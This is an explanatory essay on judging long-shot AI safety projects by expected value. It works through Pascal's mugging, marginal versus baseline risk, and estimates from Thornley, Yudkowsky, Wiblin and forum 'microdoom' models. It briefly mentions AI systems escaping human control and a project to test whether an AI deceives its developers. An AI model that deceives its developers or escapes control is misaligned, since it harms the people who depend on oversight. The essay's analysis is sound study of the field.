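# Should AI safety projects with low odds of success be judged by expected value?

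## Low odds and high expected value

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry above all that AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control and kill everyone. Most projects meant to prevent this will probably fail, and one that works may still not have mattered. Supporters often defend these projects by their expected value, which is roughly the chance of success multiplied by what is at stake. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about making decisions this way since the early eighteenth century.

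Suppose a $1 million project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the death of everyone alive. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so the project saves 8,200 lives in expectation, at about $122 per life. A second project costs the same and has a 90% chance of saving 100 people. It saves 90 lives in expectation, at about $11,100 per life. The first project's expected value is about 91 times higher, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing, while the second has only a 10% chance of failing. A funder who can make only one $1 million grant has to decide whether the higher expected value justifies accepting near-certain failure.

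### The terms of the calculation

The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. If the outcomes have values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry the umbrella. If carrying it is instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8, the outcomes keep the same order from best to worst, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has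 to decide how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The $1 million example does this by counting every life equally, so that saving 8.2 billion people is 82 million times as good as saving 100.

The project's "one in a million" chance of success is a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is that the project will prevent the catastrophe. It can't be a frequency, because nobody has a record of a million similar projects and their results. Philosophers have long used betting to explain degrees of belief. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out an analysis on which your degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Leaving aside that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich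 one, someone who gives the project a one-in-a-million chance would consider $1 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 million if the project succeeds.

The betting analysis also provides a test of consistency. A person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The test catches only inconsistency, so two people can both pass even if one puts the project's chances at one in a million and the other at one in a billion. Some people will have no single price for the ticket. They would buy it only at a low price and sell it only at a much higher one, which may be a sign that their probability is imprecise.

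The funder needs to estimate the project's marginal effect, which is the change in the probability of catastrophe from adding this project to everything other people are already doing. If the probability would be 10% without the project and 9.9999% with it, the marginal effect is a reduction of one in a million. A high baseline risk, such as the 10% here, does not by itself give any one project a large effect. A project can also increase the risk. Safety research might help a developer build a dangerous system sooner, for instance, and the expected value calculation should count such outcomes as negative.

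An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a world whose inhabitants survive but can never recover control over what happens to them. The loss would also include the generations who would otherwise have lived later, whom the $1 million example leaves out. A funder who counts them will get a much larger expected value from the same one-in-a-million chance, but that value will depend much more on a guess about how many people would live in the future.

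### What the projects are

Some AI safety projects are research agendas, which are sets of connected technical questions. In one kind of agenda, researchers look for ways to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, so that developers can predict what it will do in situations that didn't come up in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, started a different agenda in 2017, centred on engineering-heavy work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that this work had largely failed, according to its later strategy update (MIRI, 2024).

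In the same update, MIRI set out a campaign to get the world's major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until researchers understand such systems far better. MIRI described policy efforts of this kind as "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to work. MIRI was still doing policy work in October 2026, when it updated a memo collecting Chinese government statements on global AI governance.

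Training programmes work less directly, by adding people to the field. MATS, an educational research nonprofit, runs fully funded fellowships in AI alignment, security and governance. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups. MATS reports that 446 fellows took part over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

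### Three senses of success

As that 80% shows, a project's odds depend heavily on what "success" means. It could mean that the project meets its own aim, that other people adopt its result, or that the result prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. MATS does well at its own aim of supplying the field with researchers, but AI companies and governments may not act on what those researchers find, and acting on it may not avert a disaster.

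The gaps are clearer in the explanatory research agenda. It meets its own aim if the researchers find a method that reliably explains how a large network behaves. The companies that train the most powerful systems must then adopt the method, even where using it takes extra time or money. To prevent a catastrophe, the method must also reveal or correct a fault that would have led to one and that nobody would have dealt with otherwise. As an invented example, the researchers might have a 10% chance of finding the method, the companies a 10% chance of adopting it once found, and the adopted method a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The project would then be a reasonable bet as research, but would have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

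In the $1 million example, "success" means preventing the catastrophe, as it must in any calculation that multiplies the probability of success by 8.2 billion lives. Multiplying the 10% chance of a research result by the world's population would overstate the project's value by a factor of 100,000. An estimate can also be too low if it leaves out the good a project may do even when it misses its own aim. The people it trained may go on to other work, or its failure may steer others away from a dead end.

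The kind of evidence available also differs for each sense of success. A funder can count the fellows who found jobs, and can usually find out whether a company uses a technique. Nobody can directly observe that a project prevented a catastrophe, because that would require seeing how the world would have gone without the project. The expected value calculation therefore depends on the probability of preventing a catastrophe, which is the estimate that experience can do least to correct.

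### Why low odds do not make a bet bad

A project's expected value is its chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao describes a contestant who has won $50,000 for charity on a game show. The contestant can leave with the money or try a $1 million question with a 10% chance of answering correctly, losing everything if the answer is wrong. Zhao stipulates that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Trying the question is then worth $100,000 in expectation, twice as much as leaving, although it fails nine times in ten. If the top prize were $400,000, trying would be worth only $40,000 in expectation, and the contestant should leave. Since the odds are the same in both versions, they can't by themselves determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

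The same holds at much longer odds. A $1 million project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people saves one life in expectation, a poor return compared with the 90 lives of the modest project. If the project had the same chance of saving 8.2 billion people, it would save 8,200 lives in expectation, an excellent return. People already act on chances this small when the stakes are high enough. The essay *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* gives the examples of routine precautions and insurance against one-in-a-million risks.

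A low chance of success also means little until it is compared with the alternatives. MIRI thought its policy campaign would probably fail, but pursued it because the alternatives seemed even more likely to fail. When several plans aim to prevent the same catastrophe and cost about the same, the stakes are equal, so the plan with the highest expected value is the one with the largest marginal effect, however small that effect is.

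### Why high expected value does not settle the matter

One reason for doubt is that the probability estimate may be far too high. The long shot saves more lives in expectation than the modest project only if its probability of success is above 90 in 8.2 billion, or about one in 91 million. An estimate of one in a million could therefore be 90 times too high without changing the choice. That margin is generous for most purposes, but less so for an estimate that rests on judgement about an unprecedented event. Few people could say what evidence would lead them to believe one in a million rather than one in a billion. If the true figure is one in a billion, the long shot saves about eight lives in expectation, at roughly $122,000 each, and the funder should have chosen the modest project.

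The rule itself also needs a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, describes maximizing expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The best-known argument for it starts from four conditions that preferences should meet. Completeness means that a person can rank any two gambles. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out infinitely valuable outcomes. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which of them a person prefers. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

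The word "some" matters because utility in this theory is a scale fitted to a person's preferences, and the four conditions do not require it to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Suppose a funder's utility is the square root of that number. Saving 100 people then has a utility of 10, and a 90% chance of it is worth 9. Saving 8.2 billion has a utility of about 90,600, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth about 0.09. This funder prefers the modest project, which has roughly 100 times the expected utility, and violates none of the conditions. The standard theory of rational choice therefore does not by itself require anyone to pick the long shot. That conclusion also requires the claim that a moral agent should count each additional life at full value and ignore risk, which Zhao sets out to defend.

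Zhao concedes that expected value is not obviously the right standard. In one of his cases, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. The gamble saves 500 in expectation, yet many people would choose to save the 400, and that does not seem like a moral mistake. Such reactions are not very reliable evidence, though. Zhao notes that in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a large majority preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600, but most chose the gamble when the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths.

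His own argument is that each decision belongs to a long series, made up of one person's choices over a lifetime or of everybody's choices together. Over a long enough series, all but extremely risk-averse people would prefer that everyone consistently take the option with the higher expected value. If the disease case were repeated 100 times independently, always gambling would have only about a 2.8% chance of failing to beat always choosing the safe response. This argument is strong for coin flips but much weaker for one-in-a-million chances, where the averaging takes far longer. A funder who backed 100 independent projects like the example would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing any succeed, and would need to back about 690,000, at a cost of about $690 billion, for a 50% chance of at least one success.

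Critics raise several objections to judging such bets by expected value. The probabilities may be so unreliable that multiplying them by billions of lives gives a number that looks precise but contains no information. A rule that lets a big enough prize make up for any chance, however small, may also require absurd choices. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a person following the rule hands their wallet to a stranger who makes a preposterous promise. Some philosophers hold that a cautious person may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. Donors and researchers who want to make a difference may also object to devoting a fortune or a career to something that will almost certainly change nothing.

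## Which probability matters

Debates about AI safety often focus on the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)". The amount by which any one project changes that probability can be millions of times smaller.

### Three probabilities

A project's baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody carries out the project and everyone else's work continues as before. The chance that the whole effort succeeds is the probability that everyone's combined work on the problem prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The chance of making the difference is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe with this project but would have suffered one without it.

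Suppose the probability of catastrophe would be 60% if nobody worked on AI safety, and that all the work except one small project lowers it to 50%. The project lowers it by a further one in a billion, to 49.9999999%. If none of this work does any harm, the baseline risk for the project is 50%, the whole effort has about a 10% chance of success, and the project has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, the project saves about eight lives in expectation. Multiplying the same stakes by the whole effort's chance of success would give 820 million lives for the project, and multiplying them by the baseline risk would give 4.1 billion.

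The baseline risk does set a ceiling. A project can prevent a catastrophe only if one would otherwise happen, so its chance of making the difference can't be higher than the baseline risk. The exact relation is

chance of making the difference = baseline risk × chance that the project prevents the catastrophe, given that one would otherwise happen

In the example, the last factor is one in 500 million. Raising the baseline risk from 50% to 100% would only double the product, while one reasonable person's estimate of the last factor could be thousands of times another's. The last factor may also be lower when the baseline risk is higher. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain often think so because the problem looks very hard to solve, which is also a reason to expect less from any one project.

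### God's coin

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI alignment, applied this distinction to Pascal's mugging in a short April 2026 post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He thinks two groups are mistaken. The first says that anyone who works on AI safety has fallen for a Pascal's mugging, because a huge payoff has distracted them from a tiny probability. The second replies that this can't be right, because p(doom) is high.

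He answers the second group with a story. In the story, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is "1 in a bajillion", but he reminds you that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a 50% probability.

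The coin would land heads half the time anyway, so the chance that handing over your wallet makes the difference is half of one in a bajillion. In expectation, that still sends five extra people to heaven. Thornley takes it as obvious that the stranger's remark about the 50% shouldn't persuade you. His first premise is that whether a choice is a Pascal's mugging depends on how likely the choice is to make a difference. His second is that a high baseline risk doesn't guarantee a high chance of making a difference, since in the alley the risk is high but your chance of changing it is negligible. It follows that people who defend AI safety work by citing p(doom) also have to argue that the person doing the work has a reasonable chance of averting the catastrophe.

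One reader on the forum LessWrong was inclined to hand over the wallet, reasoning that anyone in such a bizarre situation is far beyond anything their existing beliefs can handle. Thornley asked whether this reaction came from God's role in the example, since strangers make wild promises all the time. The reader saw the point and agreed that the offer would still be a mugging if the coin were replaced by an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth.

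Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Thornley was attacking a straw man. The reader said that everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley replied that this chance was the right probability to argue about. The complaint may describe sceptical donors fairly, but it doesn't affect the argument's logic.

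### Is the individual's chance large enough?

Some people do call AI safety a Pascal's mugging. Thornley replies that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high, or at least high enough. He says that the outcome is still very much undecided, and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence the decision-makers through a chain of other people.

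This is the weakest part of the post, because Thornley gives no number and one in a bajillion is a very low bar to beat. Suppose each person in a chain of four links has a 10% chance of persuading the next. The person at the far end then changes their mind one time in 10,000. If the chance at each link is 1%, that falls to one time in 100 million. The chance of averting a catastrophe is either figure multiplied by the chance that the persuaded leader prevents one that would otherwise have happened. But a person can start many such chains, and some have fewer than four links. One commenter reported that policymakers are fairly easy to reach, especially for educated and affluent people who look like potential donors. The argument about connections is therefore compatible with anything from a respectable chance to a minuscule one. Narrowing that range requires an explicit guess at the probability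 of each step, like those Robert Wiblin has offered.

Another question is how small a chance must be to count as Pascalian. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that people wouldn't normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a one-in-20,000 chance of winning if the tickets paid out more than they cost on average. They also don't use the word for voting, fighting in a war, or campaigning for a policy that has little chance of passing but might make nuclear war less likely.

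Readers of Thornley's post disagreed about such comparisons. One asked whether voting and searching for a cancer breakthrough were Pascal's muggings too. Another replied that a cancer researcher has a decent chance of contributing to an advance, whereas in AI safety it is harder both to make a difference and to find out whether you have. The difficulty of finding out matters more. Lottery players know the odds in advance and later learn whether they won, while an AI safety researcher may never learn either. This makes it hard to tell whether the researcher's chance is smaller than one in 20,000, but it isn't evidence that it is.

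### What society should do

A commenter on LessWrong defended the reply that Thornley had criticised. In this commenter's experience, people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society or the US government should do, and they assume that large-scale action could greatly reduce the risk. In that case, citing the risk answers a critic who has heard a lot about the stakes but very little about how likely disaster is.

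Thornley accepted this. He had mostly seen the argument used to reply to individuals worried about their own careers. In that case, it assumes that if the risk is high, so is the individual's chance of averting it, which he thought far too doubtful to leave unstated. When the question is about the world or the US government, the argument assumes that if the risk is high, the world or the government can avert it, and he was content to leave that implicit.

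A government's choice looks very different, because it could pay for thousands of researchers or restrict the development of dangerous systems. If such a programme would cut the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, the programme as a whole has a 10% chance of making the difference, which is too high to call Pascalian. Richard Y. Chappell makes the case for a collective response in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (January 2026). He argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might well not survive is enough to call for precautions and urgent further investigation, though he leaves open what form the response should take. It makes sense for such an argument to start from the baseline risk, because the question is whether the problem deserves a serious collective response at all.

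The agreement is limited, because governments that could avert a catastrophe may not try to. An individual who spends a career persuading them to try still has only a small chance of affecting the outcome. MIRI is in roughly this position with its campaign for an international halt.

Some critics have another probability in mind when they use the word "Pascalian". Defenders of work on existential risk sometimes point to the septillions of people who could live in the future. One sceptic argued that the small probability in such reasoning is the probability that those people will exist, and that a high risk of extinction makes it smaller still. The objection is sound, because preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. But it concerns the value of success, and a calculation that counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive doesn't depend on those future populations.

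### Contributions that add up

A third LessWrong commenter agreed with nearly everything in the post but thought Thornley had missed an important argument. According to this commenter, the worry about Pascal's mugging also fails if many possible actions together make a large change in the probability of catastrophe, even though each makes only a tiny one. The commenter altered the alley story to include a huge number of such actions, and taking them all was certain to bring a gain far greater than the total sacrifice. Anyone who refused each action because it had only a tiny chance of mattering would refuse them all, and everyone would go to hell.

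In the AI version, each of 10,000 altruists could cut the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so together they could cut it by ten percentage points. If they all decline because one in 100,000 seems too small to bother with, they give up a 10% chance of saving the world. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, each of them could have saved 82,000 people in expectation.

This works only if the contributions add up, and in Thornley's original alley example they don't. If a million people each give the same stranger a wallet, the chance that he can control God's coin is still one in a bajillion, because he is either telling the truth to all of them or lying to all of them. A one-in-100,000 chance can be small because the person is one of many contributors to something with a fair chance of working, or because the whole scheme is almost certainly worthless, in which case more contributors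 won't help.

The commenter added the caveat that humanity's decision to assign more people to AI safety differs somewhat from one person's decision to join, partly because the average contribution can be much larger than the next person's. If the 10,000 altruists together lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the average contribution is one in 100,000. But the early arrivals may have taken the most promising work, so the next recruit might lower the probability by only one in a million. That recruit would save 8,200 lives in expectation, which may still be a good use of a career, but a calculation based on the average would overstate the number of lives saved tenfold.

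### Subtracting the chance of causing a catastrophe

The stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI safety work has a small chance of causing doom as well as a small chance of averting it. The commenter said that most people in the field believe some well-regarded projects are making things worse, and disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into the field should take both chances into account.

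The correction is a subtraction:

reduction in the probability of catastrophe = chance of making the difference − chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened

A project with a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-125,000 chance of causing one lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by only one in 500,000. If its chance of causing a catastrophe were one in 80,000, it would raise the overall probability instead. A modest error in either estimate can therefore change whether the project seems to reduce or increase the risk. When the baseline risk is very high, a project can do less harm, because it can cause a catastrophe only where one wasn't going to happen anyway. At a baseline risk of 99%, a project can add at most one percentage point.

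The forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* turns the same idea into a test. In one case, a politician starts a movement to save an imaginary civilisation by having everybody stamp their left foot at the same time. The stamp is exactly as likely to cause doom as to prevent it, so the post calls the proposal a Pascal's mugging and advises ignoring it. Further research might pass the test, because it could reveal which foot to stamp. Expected value gives the same answer without a special rule, since equal chances of gaining and losing the same thing cancel out.

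### Yudkowsky on the whole route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", had argued about the same probabilities in 2013 with a critic who compared the case for donating to MIRI with Pascal's wager. The wager is a seventeenth-century argument that it is rational to believe in God because an eternity in heaven would outweigh anything a believer gives up. Yudkowsky replied that a large payoff doesn't make an argument Pascalian unless the probability is also low. He had complained about the same confusion in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), where his example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. He said people noticed that the payoff was large, reasoned that the argument would hold even if the probability were tiny, and then concluded that the probability was tiny.

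The critic had accused MIRI's supporters of relying on a roughly one-in-2,000 chance of saving 7 billion lives, and pointed to a recorded talk. Before watching it, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if the highest chance it gave that "friendly AI" (AI designed to be safe for humanity) would save the world was one in 2,000. He said he did not take on long-term projects at odds that low. He thought at least one effort against existential risk ought to have better odds, and that anyone who couldn't find one should start it or fund someone who would.

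The talk used much higher figures. The speaker gave an 80% probability that someone would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% probability that it would kill everyone if it had no safeguards, a 40% probability that people would succeed in creating the safeguards, and a 30% probability that current work would be the reason they succeeded. Multiplying the first two gives a 64% chance of catastrophe without safeguards. Including the third gives about a 26% chance that safeguards prevent it, and including the last gives about an 8% chance that current work makes the difference, which the talk put at 7%. Yudkowsky questioned some of the inputs but did not consider the result Pascalian. He said that a 7% chance of a large payoff is an ordinary reason to act, and that people start internet companies on that basis.

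His critic then made much the same objection as Thornley did 13 years later. For the 7% to apply to a donation, the donor would need to be 30% confident that humanity survives if this particular organisation gets the money and dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky had suggested that 30% might be too low, because whoever succeeded would probably owe something to MIRI. But an organisation can contribute to a success that would have happened without it, so the critic was right about which probability the donor needed.

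Yudkowsky's confidence made more sense when the field was tiny. A reply to *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* based MIRI's chances mainly on the fact that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work. If only one group is working on a problem, its chance of making the difference is close to the chance that the whole effort succeeds. That reasoning is much harder to apply now that MATS alone has trained hundreds of people.

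### The next dollar

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments still applies to a crowded field. When a large effort must succeed or fail as a whole, each extra dollar may raise the probability of success only slightly. He thought this was harmless. In his view, the reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome is very unlikely to work and someone uses the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next unit of effort should go elsewhere.

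Suppose an effort will succeed if total spending reaches some unknown amount, which a donor thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $100 billion. If other people spend $20 billion, the effort has a 20% chance of success. Each further dollar has a one-in-100-billion chance of making the difference between failure and success. That chance is small because the 20% is spread over 20 billion dollars. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, saving one life in expectation still costs only about $12.

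It is less clear that a funder choosing where to put the next $1 million should look at the whole route's chance of success. In a variant of the example, the donor gives a 20% chance that the effort needs less than $10 billion and an 80% chance that it needs over $1 trillion, which nobody will raise. After $20 billion of spending, the route still has a 20% chance of success, as before, but the next million dollars does nothing, because the effort either already has enough money or never will.

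An approach with poor odds can also be the better use of money. Suppose that $1 million would raise a well-funded approach's chance of success from 30% to 30.0001%, and a neglected one's from 0.03% to 0.04%. The neglected approach would still be far less likely to succeed, but the money would add 100 times as much to its chance of success. Yudkowsky argued that if donors could move their money freely between efforts, those with a moderate chance of success would displace the unlikely ones. That follows only if an extra dollar also raises the chance of success more when given to the likelier efforts, which it may not.

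Yudkowsky took the figure of one in 2,000 from the critic's accusation rather than deriving it, and adopted it as a probability at which he personally would not start a long project. He also said that he sometimes avoids doing things because of dangers that small. The difference may be that avoiding a danger often takes little effort, while a long-term project can take years. If so, what matters is the effort required, and no fixed probability can serve as a minimum.

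Knowing the chance that the whole route succeeds is still useful, because it helps explain why a project's own chance is small. Giving $1 million to the $100 billion effort in its original form has a one-in-100,000 chance of tipping it from failure to success. If the stakes are equal, spending the same $1 million on a self-contained scheme with a one-in-100,000 chance of working has the same expected value. A donor might reasonably trust the first estimate more, because other people can examine the 20% behind it and update it as the effort progresses, whereas the second may be no better than a guess. Yudkowsky similarly complained that if an argument holds however small the probability is, nothing anyone learns about the world could change its conclusion.

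These are reasons to check the numbers more carefully. But a funder who has done so and still finds the two chances equal has no reason, on expected value alone, to prefer the route with the better overall odds. Yudkowsky came close to saying this, since he thought it sensible to compare two efforts competing for money by how much each dollar spent on them would raise the probability of a good outcome.

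## Putting numbers on a project

People usually estimate a project's chance of making the difference by listing the conditions that must hold, guessing the probability of each and multiplying the guesses. A typical list has five conditions: a catastrophe would otherwise happen, the problem can be solved, the project meets its aim in time, other people adopt the result, and nobody else would have produced it soon enough. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier conditions hold.

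### A worked example

Suppose a small team spends $1 million over five years on a test that shows whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. The figures for this project are invented, although surveys give some support to one of them, a 10% baseline existential risk from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of this risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The researchers presumably expected other people's safety work to continue, so their answers are closer to the risk without this one project than to the risk with no safety work at all.

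If a catastrophe is otherwise coming, the estimator gives a 20% chance that it is of a kind that a reliable test for deception would prevent. The team has a 4% chance of ever getting the test to work and a 50% chance of doing so before it is too late, which makes 2% for the third step. Developers then have a 25% chance of using the test on the system that matters. Finally, there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have built an equally good test in time. The product is

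0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, the project saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $12 each. The table shows how the final probability changes when one factor is ten times lower, or ten times higher up to a limit of 100%.

| Factor | Estimate | Result if ten times lower | Result if ten times higher, or certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is otherwise coming | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
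| The problem can be solved | 20% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| The project meets its aim in time | 2% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developers adopt the result | 25% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Nobody else would have done it | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

A tenfold drop in any factor lowers the result tenfold, so an estimator should spend the most time on the factor they know least about, which may not be the one people argue about most. Surveys cover the baseline risk, for example, but not the chance that a rival team would have built the same test. If all five factors are ten times lower, the result is one in 10 billion, and the project saves less than one life in expectation. If all five are at their highest values in the table, the result is one in five.

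The factors also depend on one another. If a small team managed to build the test in five years, the problem was probably easier than it looked, and other teams would probably have solved it too. An estimator might start with a 50% chance that nobody else would build the test, but lower that to 10% after assuming that this team succeeded. Multiplying by the original 50% would make the answer five times too high. If another team would have finished two years later, the first team makes a difference only if the test was needed during those two years.

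### Wiblin's early estimate

In the mid-2010s Robert Wiblin, who writes about choosing a career that does the most good, published a chain of this kind to show that people could support AI safety research without relying on infinitesimal probabilities. He suggested that someone in the field might believe humanity had a 10% chance of creating a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance of being able to solve the safety problem by working on it harder and earlier. Five suitable people who started immediately and continued for their whole careers might contribute 1% of that 30%. Multiplying the three numbers gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 percentage points, or about one in 17,000.

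As a check on the 1%, Wiblin noted that five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%, which implies a field of about 25 people. In a field of 2,000, five more people increase the effort by only 0.25%. If their contribution shrinks in proportion, each person's share falls by a factor of 80. But a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century now looks very low compared with the forecasts discussed below, and raising it to nearly 100% would increase each person's share about tenfold. With both changes, each person's chance is about one in 130,000.

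Wiblin defined success as making an AI significantly more aligned with human values. An AI could be better aligned because of the team's work and yet have been safe enough without it, so an estimate of the chance of preventing a catastrophe needs at least one more factor. He also wrote that the problem might turn out to be imaginary, fairly easy, a close call or almost impossible. Extra work matters most if it is a close call, and he thought people had done too little research to rule that out. He accepted that critics might reasonably find his numbers far too optimistic, but wanted them to argue about the numbers instead of dismissing the work as a Pascal's mugging.

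### Microdooms

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so Wiblin's original figure equals 60 microdooms per person. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum used this unit to estimate the effect of one more career in AI safety. Its three models are deliberately simple and assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The first model has diminishing returns. It starts with 350 people in the field and supposes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, and one additional career averts 49 microdooms. The following formula reproduces that figure:

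reduction with n workers = 0.2 × ln n ÷ ln 100,000

Going from 350 workers to 351 lowers the risk by 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln 100,000, or 49.6 microdooms, which matches the post's figure apart from rounding. Under this formula, every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, so each additional person contributes less as the field grows. One more career lowers the risk by approximately 17,400 microdooms divided by the number of people already at work.

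The field has grown since then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, compared with 400 workers in 2022. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. One more career averts about 16 microdooms in a field of 1,100, about 9 in a field of 2,000 and 3.5 in a field of 5,000.

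These counts are rough because they depend on who qualifies. The 2025 count listed ten technical staff at one centre, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18. Someone at another institute said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The number of people who will join the field during a newcomer's career also matters, since they may do the same work.

The estimate depends much less on the size of the ideal workforce than on the assumed 20-point reduction in risk. Raising the ideal workforce from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original 49 microdooms only to 35. But the estimate is proportional to the risk reduction, which is a guess. If a workforce of 100,000 could lower the risk by only two points, one more career in a field of 2,000 would avert 0.9 microdooms. The post's conclusion that an additional career averts at least one microdoom therefore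 doesn't hold if we assume both a larger field and a more modest reduction.

Another of the post's models is linear. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and everyone contributes equally, each new career averts about 10 microdooms.

The remaining model accounts for differences between people. It assumes that the 350 workers together lower the risk by ten percentage points and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people have 90% of the impact. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, which is ten percentage points divided by 350. The median is only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, less than the mean. The median and 90th percentile depend on how one fits the curve. An exact Pareto distribution with the same mean and the same 10–90 split has a median of about 25 and a 90th percentile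 of about 118.

Whether a newcomer should use the mean or the median depends on what they know about their own ability. Another forum author, who built a spreadsheet for estimating the value of an AI safety career, argued for the mean. The author reasoned that someone who has no idea how good they will be should treat themselves as a random draw from the field, with a small chance of being exceptional. One reader replied that people do have some idea, since a published researcher who can get into a top doctoral programme has better prospects than someone without that record. The author agreed that people should reconsider once they have evidence about their ability.

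Another problem with the spreadsheet's first version was that it divided the whole community's chance of averting disaster by the expected number of researchers, which overstates what the next person adds. In the logarithmic model above, the average exceeds the next person's contribution by a factor of ln n, or about 7.6 for a field of 2,000. A reader pointed this out and suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts the risk by a fixed fraction, perhaps 5–10%. If the baseline risk is 10% and effort is measured by headcount, the next person in a field of 2,000 averts about four to seven microdooms. The author then added a correction to the spreadsheet.

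Another reader doubted that any smooth curve could describe the field. A hundred times as many talented people might achieve nothing if they worked separately, but solve the problem if they joined the right organisation. The next person's contribution could therefore be close to zero or far above the average, depending on where they worked. Readers also said that safety researchers could do harm by giving decision-makers false confidence, publishing dangerous ideas or drawing people into building more powerful AI.

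### The break-even probability

A funder doesn't always need an exact estimate. It can be enough to know how likely success must be for the project to match the best alternative, and then to judge whether the project clears that bar. Counting only lives saved,

break-even probability = cost of the project ÷ (cost of saving one life elsewhere × lives at stake)

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the money it directed to malaria nets in 2022–2024 saved one life per $5,500 on average. At that cost, $1 million saves about 182 lives. A $1 million project that might save all 8.2 billion people would save as many lives in expectation if its probability of success were about one in 45 million. At a round figure of $5,000 per life, that probability would be about one in 41 million.

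Averting one microdoom saves 8,200 lives in expectation, and saving that many with malaria nets would cost about $45 million. A career that averts 9 microdooms would then be worth about $400 million in donations to nets, far more than any plausible salary.

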